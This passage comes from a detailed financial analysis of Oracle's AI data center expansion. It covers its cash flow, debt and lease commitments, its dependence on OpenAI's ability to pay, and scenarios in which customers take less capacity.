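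Rijo reported that Alphabet, another large builder, also sold new shares, raising $12.4 billion, along with $28.7 billion of notes. But Oracle's stock sales were much larger relative to its revenue. Oracle sold $20 billion of stock in the quarter to August 2026, more than its $19.3 billion in revenue for that quarter. Alphabet's stock sale equaled about a tenth of its third-quarter revenue of $127.6 billion.

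Like Oracle, Alphabet has made very large commitments to future spending. Its latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of them, some extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The total is a little over two years of Alphabet's revenue at the current rate.

The contrast sceptics draw is clearest in the companies' profits. Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter was $40.6 billion, almost twice what Oracle earned in all of fiscal 2026. Alphabet's services division, which includes search and YouTube, brought in about three-quarters of its revenue, and its cloud business produced only 27% of its operating profit.

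Amazon fits the argument less well. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating profit in the third quarter, so Amazon pays for new data centers largely with profits from existing ones and only partly with profits from retail. Compared with Amazon, Oracle mainly lacks a large, established cloud business. AWS's quarterly revenue of $46.0 billion was about six times OCI's.

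Oracle also has less room to borrow through a few bad years. It owed $125.3 billion at the end of August, or 2.7 times its operating cash flow for the previous twelve months. Excluding prepayments from that cash flow, the ratio was four. S&P rates Oracle BBB-, one step above junk, while the four larger companies have long held much higher ratings.

Investors have also worried about the larger companies, despite their higher profits. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published its third-quarter results, partly because investors worried about how fast it was using cash, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The company expected to spend $220 billion in calendar 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, defended the spending much as Oracle's executives do, telling investors that customers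 were "gobbling up" new capacity and that AWS's sales would grow 40% in each of the next two years.

### Job cuts and asset sales

Oracle could also raise cash by cutting costs or selling assets. In late January 2026, just before Oracle announced the raise, TD Cowen discussed cuts of 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, which it thought could free $8 billion to $10 billion of cash flow. It also said Oracle might sell Cerner, the health records company Oracle bought in 2022 for about $28 billion. Even $10 billion a year would have covered only about a third of Oracle's free cash flow deficit for the twelve months to August.

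Oracle did cut costs, though its accounts suggest that it saved much less than TD Cowen's figure. Its restructuring expenses rose from $374 million in fiscal 2025 to $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026. These include severance pay, the cost of closing operations and asset write-downs, so the number of job losses cannot be worked out from them. Oracle recorded almost half of the 2026 expenses in the quarter to May, when it credited "operating efficiency actions" with helping its profit.

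Severance uses cash before it produces savings. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle spent $5.6 billion on sales, research, services and administration, $389 million less than a year earlier. At that rate it saves about $1.6 billion a year. If those costs would otherwise have grown by 4%, the annual saving is closer to $2.5 billion. Oracle may also have saved money in its cloud and software operations, but the cost of running new data centers hides any reduction there.

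Oracle had not sold Cerner by September. It was preparing an AI version of Cerner's patient records system in June, and in September it told investors that its health business was growing faster.

Oracle did sell smaller assets in fiscal 2026, including its stake in the chip designer Ampere and warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) in the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy. It received $5.8 billion from investments that were sold or matured that year, up from $0.8 billion in fiscal 2025.

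These sales also made Oracle's profit growth look stronger. Its adjusted earnings per share rose 27% in fiscal 2026, to $7.63. Without the one-time investment gains, they rose 13%, to $6.83. The sales provide cash only once, whereas job cuts continue to save money in later years.

Oracle got some short-term help from arrangements with its equipment manufacturers, which brought in a net $3.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle classifies this money as financing and leaves it out of free cash flow. In the quarter to August 2026, $0.8 billion went back to the manufacturers.

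Oracle has not cut its dividend, an obvious source of savings. It paid shareholders $5.8 billion in fiscal 2026, more than its cost cuts seem to save in a year. A dividend cut would let Oracle borrow less, but investors might see it as a sign of distress, which could make new shares harder to sell. Oracle had already almost stopped buying back stock, spending only $95 million in fiscal 2026.

All these measures are small compared with the amounts Oracle has raised from investors or received early from customers. In The Daily Upside's *Will Wall Street Stomach Oracle's Costly AI Transformation?*, Scott Bickley, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, said Oracle lacked "the luxury of frivolous or unbridled capex spending". But he thought Oracle's existing revenue could help it carry its debt if funding dried up.

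### Telling growth from strain

Oracle's defenders reply that a company growing this fast should have negative free cash flow. In Magouyrk's one-gigawatt example, the equipment for a site costs about $25 billion, and the site then produces roughly $7.7 billion a year before interest and tax.

If Oracle bought the equipment for one such site each year and each site started earning a year later, its free cash flow would be minus $25 billion in the first year, minus $17 billion in the second, minus $10 billion in the third and minus $2 billion in the fourth. It would turn positive in the fifth year, when four finished sites would bring in more than the cost of equipping the next one.

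If Oracle instead doubles the number of new sites each year, the deficit grows from $25 billion in the first year to $42 billion in the second and $77 billion in the third, even though every site is equally profitable. A large deficit alone therefore does not show that the data centers are bad investments. It does mean that Oracle needs investors to fund it for longer and will have more unfinished sites if they stop.

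A better test is whether Oracle would produce cash if it only replaced worn-out equipment. Its capex in fiscal 2026 was about seven times its depreciation, so most of that spending probably went on growth. At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $127.8 billion of property and equipment, which would cost about $21 billion a year to replace over six years. Its operations produced $31.0 billion of cash in the twelve months to that date, excluding prepayments. After replacement spending, about $10 billion would remain, enough to pay the dividend.

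This supports Oracle's case, though the margin is thin. If the equipment lasted only four years, replacing it would cost $32 billion a year and the surplus would disappear. However, some equipment had not yet begun to earn revenue, so the calculation probably understates what the equipment will produce.

Past spending should also raise operating cash flow as new sites open, and so far it has. Excluding prepayments, Oracle's operating cash flow rose from $21.5 billion in the twelve months to August 2025 to $31.0 billion in the following twelve. The $9.5 billion increase equals 34% of Oracle's $27.4 billion of capex in the earlier period. In Magouyrk's example, a site produces about 31% of its equipment cost each year. The comparison is rough because operating cash flow also depends on Oracle's other businesses and on when customers pay their bills. Still, the increase would probably have been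 smaller if the new data centers were earning far less than planned.

Oracle can also still afford its interest. Operating profit covered interest 4.9 times in fiscal 2025, 4.5 times in fiscal 2026 and 4.7 times in the quarter to August 2026. These figures exclude interest on the more expensive notes it sold in November.

Oracle's spending forecasts are less reassuring. Its capex in fiscal 2026 was $5.7 billion above even the higher forecast it gave in December (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). Such overruns make its funding needs hard to predict, which matters more for a company that cannot cover them from its own profits. The extra spending may still reflect good contracts, since Oracle's backlog also grew. But investors now charge Oracle much more to borrow, as the interest rates it accepted in November show.

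Fast growth only partly explains why Oracle depends so heavily on investors. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, when it was already four times the size of OCI. Alphabet could pay for most of that expansion, and for the computing its own products need, from its operating cash flow.

Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* that capex would have to fall, contracts turn into cash and margins rise for Oracle to reach its forecast of more than $30 billion in free cash flow in fiscal 2029. He considered the backlog the strongest part of the plan and the financing the weakest, because prepayments and customer-supplied hardware make Oracle more dependent on a few large AI buyers.

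Much depends on how far capex falls. If Oracle still spent $50 billion on capex in fiscal 2029, about a third less than in the twelve months to August 2026, its operations would have to generate more than $80 billion in cash. That is over two and a half times what they generated in those twelve months, excluding prepayments.

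## Will OpenAI and the other customers pay?

Oracle can reach its cash flow targets only if its customers pay for the capacity they have ordered, and OpenAI has ordered far more than anyone else. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, while its reported contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year. To pay in full, OpenAI will have to grow quickly or keep raising money from investors, and probably both.

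### OpenAI's share of the backlog

Oracle does not publish how much of its RPO comes from OpenAI. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports finding no figure in Oracle's filings or either company's public statements. According to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*, S&P put the share in July 2026 at roughly half of the $638 billion total, which would be about $319 billion.

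The $300 billion contract that the press reported gives a slightly lower share than S&P's estimate. It equaled 66% of RPO in August 2025, but this fell to 47% in May 2026 and 45% in August 2026 as Oracle signed other customers. S&P's estimate may be higher because OpenAI also uses the Abilene campus, which was running before the contract was due to begin.

OpenAI's share could also be lower. In September 2025, Moody's analysts referred to $300 billion of recently signed "contracts" without naming the customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle's AI deals bring revenue potential but raise credit concerns* (2025). If a tenth of that sum came from other customers, OpenAI's share in August 2026 would be about 41%.

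Some of Oracle's other large customers are better able to pay than others. Fitch named xAI and Meta alongside OpenAI as major customers (*Fitch affirms Oracle’s BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments*, 2025), and Nvidia made new commitments later that year. Meta and Nvidia earn large profits from their other businesses. xAI relies more on outside money, and its owner, SpaceX, was seeking roughly $40 billion in October 2026 to buy its own chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026).

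Prepayments give Oracle only limited protection if any of these customers doesn't pay. The $16.0 billion it had received for equipment by August 2026 equals 2.4% of the backlog.

### What the contract guarantees

Under American accounting rules, a company can count a contract in its RPO only if the contract is enforceable and the company judges that the customer will probably pay. The company generally leaves out any period that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. If Oracle counts the full $300 billion, OpenAI probably cannot cancel without such a penalty, but the penalty could still be much smaller than the remaining contract price.

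Neither Oracle nor OpenAI has published their contract, so outsiders don't know what OpenAI would owe if it canceled, or whether it can delay or reduce its orders. Oracle warns in its *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) that late deliveries of components could expose it to penalties or other contractual remedies, so OpenAI might have grounds to pay less if Oracle opened a site late.

Most of the money is also years away. Oracle expected to recognize about 13% of its $664 billion backlog, or about $86 billion from all customers, as revenue in the twelve months after August 2026, according to the quarterly filing Mark cited. OpenAI's contract was due to begin only in 2027, so most of its payments fall after that period.

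If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle could sue for its lost income. A court would normally subtract whatever Oracle earned, or reasonably could have earned, by renting the capacity to someone else. If OpenAI went bankrupt, American law would let it abandon the contract, and Oracle would have to claim damages alongside other unsecured creditors. Because Oracle would want to keep its largest tenant and OpenAI needs computing capacity to earn anything, the companies would be more likely to renegotiate before a lawsuit or bankruptcy, using the contract's terms mostly as bargaining power.

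Oracle acknowledges much of this risk in its annual report. It says that some customers may be "highly leveraged" and that credit checks and prepayments cannot remove the risk of non-payment. If a key customer could not pay, Oracle could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" and might be unable to find new tenants on acceptable terms.

Oracle has been more confident in public. On 20 November 2026 it said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It said the vendor financing it had described to investors in October was in place, and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Oracle posted the statement one minute after the stock market closed, and its shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026).

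The statement covers whether Oracle can afford to build the data centers. Unlike Oracle's February post on X, it doesn't address whether OpenAI can pay. If anything, full funding increases Oracle's risk, because Oracle would still owe its lenders and suppliers if OpenAI didn't pay in full.

### What OpenAI earns and what it owes

OpenAI closed the third quarter of 2026 with net annualized revenue of $50 billion, up 77% from a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Annualized revenue is a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Investors had been circulating a figure of $70 billion, and Mark attributed the gap to accounting. Net revenue normally excludes money that a company passes on to partners, so it better indicates what OpenAI can spend.

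OpenAI's annual bill from Oracle is less certain than the $60 billion average suggests. In Magouyrk's example, a customer pays $10 billion a year for a gigawatt, so the 4.5 gigawatts in OpenAI's contract would cost $45 billion a year. At that price, $300 billion would cover almost seven years, so OpenAI may have agreed to a higher price than in his example or a longer term than the reports imply.

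The only relevant figure in Oracle's own filings is lower still. Capefearadvisors noted that in June 2025 Oracle disclosed, without naming the customer, a contract it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. OpenAI may have expanded that contract later or signed another. Either way, OpenAI's payments should start below the average and rise as more sites open.

The table shows how large Oracle's bill would be in autumn 2028 if OpenAI's revenue grew at different rates from $50 billion.

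| OpenAI's yearly growth | Annualized revenue, autumn 2027 | Annualized revenue, autumn 2028 | $45 billion as a share of 2028 revenue | $60 billion as a share of 2028 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $89 billion | $157 billion | 29% | 38% |
| 40% | $70 billion | $98 billion | 46% | 61% |
| 20% | $60 billion | $72 billion | 63% | 83% |

The contract looks affordable if OpenAI keeps growing at 77%. If growth slows to 40%, which would still be fast, payments to Oracle alone would take about half of OpenAI's revenue or more, before salaries, research and other suppliers.

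OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company's growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and sped up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, Deutscher reported. The slowdown lends some support to the claim by Oracle's February noteholders that OpenAI was missing its targets, though OpenAI could have slowed down and still met them. The recovery suggests that OpenAI's revenue depends heavily on how its latest model compares with its rivals' models, and Oracle's contract runs for much longer than any model has stayed ahead.

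OpenAI has also made large commitments to other suppliers. In July, The Information put its total chip and data center commitments at more than $665 billion, according to Deutscher. That total presumably includes the Oracle contract, which would leave about $365 billion for other suppliers. Paying the full amount evenly over six years would cost OpenAI about $111 billion a year, more than twice its current revenue.

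Five months earlier, Lichtenberg and Roytburg had put OpenAI's obligations at more than $1 trillion and its revenue at about $20 billion. Those figures are probably not comparable with the newer ones, which make OpenAI's position look much better. Growth of 77% to $50 billion implies that OpenAI's annual revenue was already about $28 billion in autumn 2025, and the trillion-dollar total may include deals that were not yet binding.

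OpenAI has little record of paying Oracle on this scale. No customer accounted for 10% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, capefearadvisors noted, so Oracle recognized less than $6.7 billion from OpenAI that year. The $60 billion annual average is about nine times that limit.

### How much OpenAI has raised

OpenAI is private and does not publish its cash flow, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much outside money it needs. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. Investors wired it another $11 billion on 6 November, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited by Deutscher. OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more in the same round, for a total of $20 billion.

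The March round and the November payment total $133 billion. If OpenAI received all of the March money and spent nothing elsewhere, that would pay Oracle for a little over two years at $60 billion a year. The $11 billion alone would last about two months.

The smaller November round does not necessarily mean investors were losing interest. They valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so even the full $20 billion would buy only 1.6% of the company. OpenAI also plans to go public in 2027, and may have wanted only enough cash to last until then.

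At that valuation, OpenAI could pay Oracle for a year by selling just under 5% of itself. Existing shareholders could probably accept that for several years if the company kept growing. But if its value fell by three-quarters, OpenAI would have to sell about 19% of itself to make one year's payment. Its ability to pay therefore depends on its share price as well as its sales, and both would probably fall if customers lost interest in its products.

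Nvidia and Amazon, which have invested in OpenAI, also sell AI chips and computing capacity, so a slump in AI spending would hurt their sales just when OpenAI needed more money from them.

### If OpenAI took only half

Suppose Oracle has built and equipped all 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI then takes only half. Suppose also that Oracle takes six months to find other tenants for the remaining 2.25 gigawatts, and that they pay a third less than OpenAI's price.

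By Magouyrk's figures, a gigawatt brings in $10 billion a year at full price and costs about $2.3 billion a year to run, not counting equipment. The calculation assumes that Oracle bought the equipment itself and that running costs stay the same while half the capacity is unused. The second assumption is slightly pessimistic because idle chips use less power. Interest and tax are not included.

| Case | Oracle's yearly income from the capacity | Cash left after running costs | Change from the contract |
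|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI takes all of it | $45.0 billion | $34.5 billion | none |
| OpenAI takes half, first year | $30.0 billion | $19.5 billion | −$15.0 billion |
| OpenAI takes half, later years | $37.5 billion | $27.0 billion | −$7.5 billion |
| OpenAI takes half and Oracle finds no one else | $22.5 billion | $12.0 billion | −$22.5 billion |

If OpenAI's price is closer to the reported $60 billion a year, each loss is a third larger.

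Oracle would still receive cash in every case. Its target of more than $30 billion in free cash flow in fiscal 2029 presumably depends on the full contract. Subtracting these losses would leave about $15 billion if fiscal 2029 were the first year of the cutback, $22.5 billion if new tenants had already moved in, and $7.5 billion if half the capacity stayed empty all year.

If customers cut back as early as fiscal 2028, Oracle's loss that year would probably be smaller than in the table, because several of the sites will have only just opened, but it would be harder to cover. S&P expects Oracle to run a cash deficit of about $25 billion that year, according to BondbloX's *Oracle downgraded to BBB- by S&P*, and Oracle has already raised all the new money allowed under the cap it set itself in October.

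Oracle could also stay cash-positive on re-let capacity and still make almost no profit. At a third below the original price, a gigawatt brings in $6.7 billion a year, while its full yearly cost, including equipment, is $6.5 billion. Oracle would keep about $200 million per gigawatt before interest on the money it borrowed for the chips.

An early warning from OpenAI could leave Oracle much better off, because Oracle buys equipment shortly before a site opens and might be able to cancel or redirect some of its orders. Equipment for 2.25 gigawatts costs about $56 billion. Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings, under leases that can last 15 to 20 years.

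### Who else would rent the capacity

The argument that Oracle could find new tenants is that computing capacity was scarce in 2026. Nearly all of Oracle's GPUs were in use, and it renewed or resold expiring capacity at higher prices. PPC Land reported that S&P, though concerned about OpenAI, also considered demand strong because Oracle kept signing contracts even after it began requiring prepayment.

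Demand for AI could hold up even if OpenAI ran into trouble. If ChatGPT lost users to a rival, the rival would need more chips to serve them. Anthropic, another AI developer, reported third-quarter revenue more than twelve times as high as a year earlier, according to Deutscher. A company growing that fast might take over a finished data center rather than spend years building one.

Even so, Oracle has never had to find new users for this much capacity. 2.25 gigawatts would support about 800,000 GPUs at the ratio of chips to power in Oracle's summer 2026 deliveries, or somewhat fewer if newer chips draw more power. After the renewals in the quarter to May 2026, Oracle had to find new users for only about 2,800 GPUs.

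A broader slump would be much worse, because potential tenants might weaken at the same time. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that all six of the largest hyperscalers will have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. The six are Oracle; Meta and SpaceX, whose businesses already rent from Oracle; and Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which could otherwise take over some of Oracle's capacity. Most of the other five could borrow far more easily than Oracle, but if investors turned against AI spending, these companies would probably cut their own orders before taking on someone else's data centers.

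If OpenAI halved all its commitments, it would give up about $150 billion of computing from Oracle and more than $180 billion of chips and computing from others. Oracle could then also be competing for new customers with several of those suppliers, including Microsoft, which had 45% of its commercial backlog tied to OpenAI early in 2026.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of the spare capacity for their own products, an advantage that S&P noted in its July downgrade, according to The Decoder. Oracle has much less computing of its own to run, so it would have to accept lower prices or leave the chips idle.

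The cause of any shortfall therefore matters as much as its size. If OpenAI loses business to a rival while demand for AI keeps growing, a discount of a third seems reasonable, perhaps even too large. If OpenAI cuts back because customers everywhere are spending less on AI, the discount would probably be larger, and much of the capacity could stay empty for more than six months.

### What would settle the question

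OpenAI's planned listing should provide the most useful evidence. To sell shares to the public in the United States, OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts, including its cash flow, and describe its large commitments. It would normally also have to file its most important contracts, though it could black out prices and other sensitive terms. Investors could then see whether OpenAI can cancel or postpone its orders from Oracle, and how much it owes each year.

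Oracle's annual report due in mid-2027 could give the first official figure for how much it earns from its largest customer. Companies must disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of their revenue, although they need not name it. Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027, so the threshold would be about $9 billion. At Magouyrk's price, OpenAI would reach that by using 0.9 gigawatts for a full year.

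OpenAI's payments for the next large campuses will be a stronger test of the contract than its payments for Abilene. Oracle said in its November statement that the Shackelford site had all its permits and that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems would be handed over there within weeks. Doubts about the contract should shrink if OpenAI accepts that capacity on schedule and pays for it from its own revenue, but they should grow if it asks for later delivery or easier terms, or needs another large funding round to pay each year's bill.

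To show what another customer would pay for OpenAI's share of its data center capacity, Oracle would need to re-lease a block of several hundred megawatts, preferably when AI companies were finding it harder to raise money. Disclosures about OpenAI can't establish that price.

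## How much does Oracle really owe?

Oracle has to pay its lenders, and its landlords once its data centers open, even if customers take less computing than they ordered. Estimates of how much it owes vary widely. On 2 November 2026 Moody's put Oracle's adjusted debt at more than four times its yearly EBITDA, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Later that month Rod Dubitsky put Oracle's leverage at 9.3 in his newsletter article *AI Patient Zero* (2026). Most of the gap probably comes from rent on data centers that developers have not finished building.

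### Reported debt

At the end of August 2026 Oracle owed $125.3 billion in notes, bank loans and short-term borrowings, according to its balance sheet (Oracle, 2026). The $10 billion of notes it sold in November brought the total to about $135.3 billion, assuming it made no large repayments in the autumn. Dubitsky uses almost the same figure.

Oracle does not publish EBITDA in its results, but it can be calculated from operating profit. In the twelve months to August 2026, Oracle had operating profit of $23.1 billion, after subtracting $9.4 billion of depreciation and $1.5 billion of amortisation. Adding those back gives EBITDA of $33.9 billion, which excludes one-time investment gains such as the profit on Ampere. Oracle's reported debt after the November sale was 4.0 times its EBITDA.

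Analysts can get a lower ratio from the same accounts. Many add back the cost of employee stock awards, which uses no cash, and restructuring costs, which they treat as temporary. That raises Oracle's EBITDA to $40.2 billion and lowers the ratio to 3.4. Others subtract cash from debt. On that basis Oracle owed $88.3 billion at the end of August, or 2.6 times the unadjusted EBITDA. CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* put net leverage at 2.8 after the November 2025 quarter. Net leverage looks stable partly because Oracle keeps raising money before it spends it, but that cash would be available to repay debt only if Oracle stopped buying chips.

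Oracle's February prospectus gave a much larger figure, $174.5 billion of debt on 30 November 2025. This matches the total liabilities on the balance sheet in Oracle's quarterly filing, with $37.8 billion due within a year and $136.7 billion due later. Only about $108 billion of that was borrowed money. The rest included taxes, lease liabilities and services that customers had paid for but not yet received. By August 2026 total liabilities had reached $236.1 billion.

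### Adding leases and other commitments

When a lease begins, Oracle records its future rent as a liability, discounting each payment because money due later is worth less than money due now. Oracle's long-term liabilities for ordinary operating leases rose from $11.5 billion in May 2025 to $30.6 billion in August 2026. It also has finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases on credit. In May 2026 it held $7.5 billion of assets under those leases and probably owed a similar amount on them. Together the two kinds of lease add roughly $38 billion to Oracle's obligations, not counting operating lease rent due within a year.

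On 30 November 2025, Oracle also had $248 billion in commitments for leases that had not yet begun. Calcbench's *Oracle* (2026) calculates that these commitments had grown by 24,822% in five years, which implies that they started at about $1 billion. It also reports that they had risen again by the end of February 2026.

That $248 billion is the sum of many years of rent, so it overstates what Oracle would have to pay to settle it today. Spread evenly over 17 years, the midpoint of Oracle's stated range of lease lengths, it comes to $14.6 billion a year. At an interest rate of 7%, the coupon on the three-year notes Oracle sold in November 2026, those payments are worth about $142 billion today, with each dollar of the last year's rent counted as 32 cents.

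Purchase commitments are harder to estimate. CreditSights found $10 billion of new obligations to buy cloud capacity in the November 2025 filing. A year later, Dubitsky estimated that leases and equipment purchase contracts totaled $300 billion, on top of Oracle's debt. Subtracting the $248 billion of leases leaves roughly $52 billion for purchases, but the lease total has since changed.

Finally, there is the $5 billion of preferred stock, which resembles debt only until it converts into common shares in January 2029.

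The table adds each obligation in turn and compares the running total with EBITDA of $33.9 billion.

| Obligation | Amount added | Running total | Multiple of EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported debt, August 2026 | $125 billion | $125 billion | 3.7 |
| Notes sold in November 2026 | $10 billion | $135 billion | 4.0 |
| Leases on the balance sheet | $38 billion | $173 billion | 5.1 |
| Signed leases not yet begun, discounted | $142 billion | $315 billion | 9.3 |
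| Purchase commitments | $52 billion | $367 billion | 10.8 |
| Preferred stock | $5 billion | $372 billion | 11.0 |

Without discounting, the future leases would raise the final ratio to 14.1. But up to $14 billion may appear in both lease rows, because a few of the leases that Oracle had signed by November 2025 have since begun. Once leases count as debt, the rent on them should also be added back to EBITDA, since paying rent is how Oracle pays off that debt. If rent on the current operating leases is about $3 billion a year, the third ratio falls from 5.1 to 4.7.

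More seriously, the last few rows include the cost of data centers that have not opened, while EBITDA includes none of the revenue they should bring in. Oracle expected the leases to begin by fiscal 2028, when it also plans to finish adding seven gigawatts of capacity, so the leases and the new capacity probably cover many of the same sites. By Magouyrk's figures, seven gigawatts would produce about $54 billion a year after running costs. If customers pay as expected, adding that to today's EBITDA would lower the 9.3 ratio to 3.6. If the new sites earned only half the expected revenue, the ratio would be 6.0. These figures leave out whatever Oracle still has to borrow, or owes to suppliers, for the chips.

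### What the published figures count

S&P's estimate is the lowest recent one. Its analyst Andrew Chang put Oracle's leverage at 3.6 in May 2026 and expected it to peak at 4.4 over the next two fiscal years, according to a news analysis carried by the exchange operator Euronext. Dividing Oracle's reported debt in May by that year's EBITDA, with stock awards and restructuring costs added back, also gives 3.6. Oracle had about $34 billion of leases on its balance sheet and $32 billion of cash and securities, so including the former and subtracting the latter would make little difference.

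Moody's adjusted debt normally includes leases that have begun. Oracle's debt and leases came to about $163 billion at the end of August, or 4.4 times EBITDA with rent added back, which fits a published figure of "more than four". Moody's told investors that Oracle's leverage "could approach 5x temporarily", the journalist Vidya Ranganathan reported, and it thought the whole AI building program, including chips and leases, might cost more than $500 billion. Moody's treats leases that have not begun as a future risk, while Dubitsky counts them as part of what Oracle owes now.

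The $135 billion of debt and $300 billion of leases and purchase contracts that Dubitsky lists total $435 billion, which is 12.8 times Oracle's EBITDA for the last twelve months. To reach his figure of 9.3, he must have discounted some of the commitments, left some out, or used a higher EBITDA figure. Adding only the discounted future leases to Oracle's existing debt and leases also gives 9.3, though the match may be a coincidence.

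Dubitsky's ratio of 9.3 is a useful measure of how much Oracle has promised relative to what it earns now. It is less useful for comparing Oracle with other borrowers, because most published leverage ratios leave out leases that have not begun. Rating agencies also set their limits for narrower measures of debt, and Fitch has separate limits for leverage with and without rent, so the 9.3 is not directly comparable with the ratio of about 3 that Dubitsky says an investment-grade rating requires.

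Dubitsky also estimated the building program's funding shortfall if customers broke their contracts. He put the shortfall at about $172 billion if they paid 75% of what they had promised, and about $514 billion if they paid only 25%. Each percentage point that customers fail to pay therefore adds about $6.8 billion, slightly more than 1% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog. At that rate, the shortfall would be close to zero if customers paid in full.

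So even his pessimistic calculation implies that the contracts, if honored, would cover the program. It also seems to leave out what Oracle could recover by renting the capacity to someone else or save by canceling chip orders. Both would be difficult in a slump, but Oracle would probably manage some of each, so his shortfalls are best read as the upper end of the range.

### Loans that Oracle's rent repays

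Project loans pay for most of the buildings Oracle will rent. For each site, the developer usually sets up a separate company, puts in some money from its own investors and borrows the rest from banks. The banks consider Oracle's lease when deciding how much to lend. During construction, the developer typically pays interest out of the loan. Once Oracle moves in, its rent covers the interest and gradually repays the loan. If Oracle stopped paying, the lenders could take over the building, but not the chips inside, which belong to Oracle or its customers.

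The largest of these financings is $38 billion for the Vantage sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Another $16 billion is for the campus in Saline, Michigan, and about $18 billion is for Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The three total about $72 billion. Adding this to Oracle's lease commitments would count the same buildings twice, because the rent repays the loans.

Oracle is not the borrower, but the loans make its expansion appear to cost less than it does. Moody's warned that Oracle's capital spending forecasts include only part of the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Wealth Professional's *Oracle’s race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line*. Leases, vendor financing and special purpose vehicles (companies set up to own a single project) fund the rest.

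The Jupiter loan has become the clearest sign of lenders' doubts. On 18 September 2026, banks in the lending group, including Santander and Jefferies, were privately quoting it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to TMTPost's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Sound loans usually trade close to 100 cents. In November, Dubitsky still cited a price of 90 cents and called it near distressed.

At 90 cents on the dollar, the lenders would lose $1.8 billion by selling the whole $18 billion loan. A buyer at that price would earn about three percentage points a year more than the loan's stated interest if the developer repaid it in full four years later. Rising interest rates probably explain little of the discount, because bank loans generally have floating rates. Their prices mostly fall when lenders think repayment is less likely.

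However, the price reflects both Oracle's credit and the risk to lenders that the site opens late or never opens. TMTPost attributed the fall to local opposition. About two weeks after Magouyrk told investors that construction was on track, *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt* (Salas, 2026) reported that Oracle had invoked force majeure. Such a clause excuses a company from a contractual duty while events outside its control prevent it from performing. Since the developer is the borrower, Oracle was more likely protecting itself from duties under its lease than from the loan directly. The difference may not matter much to the lenders, because a valid notice could delay the rent they are counting on.

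In early November an unnamed seller offered about $500 million of data center loans in a dozen pieces. One was tied to a site where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). That site appears to be Jupiter. The sale is tiny next to the $72 billion of loans on Oracle's sites, but low bids could still hurt Oracle. Banks that cannot resell old loans are less able to make new ones, and a developer that pays more to borrow will try to charge Oracle more rent.

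### Leases that outlast the customers

Oracle's leases on its new data centers run for 15 to 19 years, according to a filing quoted by TechRadar, while its AI customers sign much shorter contracts. In December 2025, Oracle expected to recognise roughly 75% of its $523 billion backlog as revenue within five years, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported. OpenAI's contract reportedly lasts about five years. Oracle acknowledges in its annual report that lease terms "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts," as quoted by capefearadvisors.

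If every site had one customer for six years, as in Magouyrk's example, and a 17-year lease, Oracle would have no contracted revenue for the last 11 years. At $14.6 billion a year, rent for those years would come to about $160 billion of the $248 billion total. Oracle says its landlords generally charge significant termination fees for leaving early.

Alex Haissl, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, told the Financial Times that Oracle was "effectively being paid for taking on lease-duration risk". On this reading, part of Oracle's profit on an AI contract is a fee for accepting that risk, because OpenAI gets a data center for five or six years without committing to the building for 17. Oracle's margin should be higher than that of a company that only passes on the cost of a building. Oracle will not know whether the fee was large enough until the first contracts expire.

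Renewals could make the mismatch much less costly. In Magouyrk's example, the building and power cost about $2.3 billion a year per gigawatt, and the first customer pays $10 billion. Oracle would need to charge a second customer only about 23% of the original price to cover those costs, because it would already have paid for the chips. Oracle might benefit from a long lease if sites with enough electricity stayed scarce and rents rose.

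However, the second customer might not want six-year-old chips. Replacing them would cost about $25 billion per gigawatt at current prices, so Oracle could face another large bill just as the first contract ended. It would then have to choose between paying rent on an outdated data center for the 11 uncovered years and investing again without knowing who would use it.

### Are customer prepayments a loan?

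Critics object to how customer prepayments appear in Oracle's accounts. The $11.4 billion that customers prepaid in the quarter to August 2026 made up almost half of Oracle's record operating cash flow of $23.1 billion.

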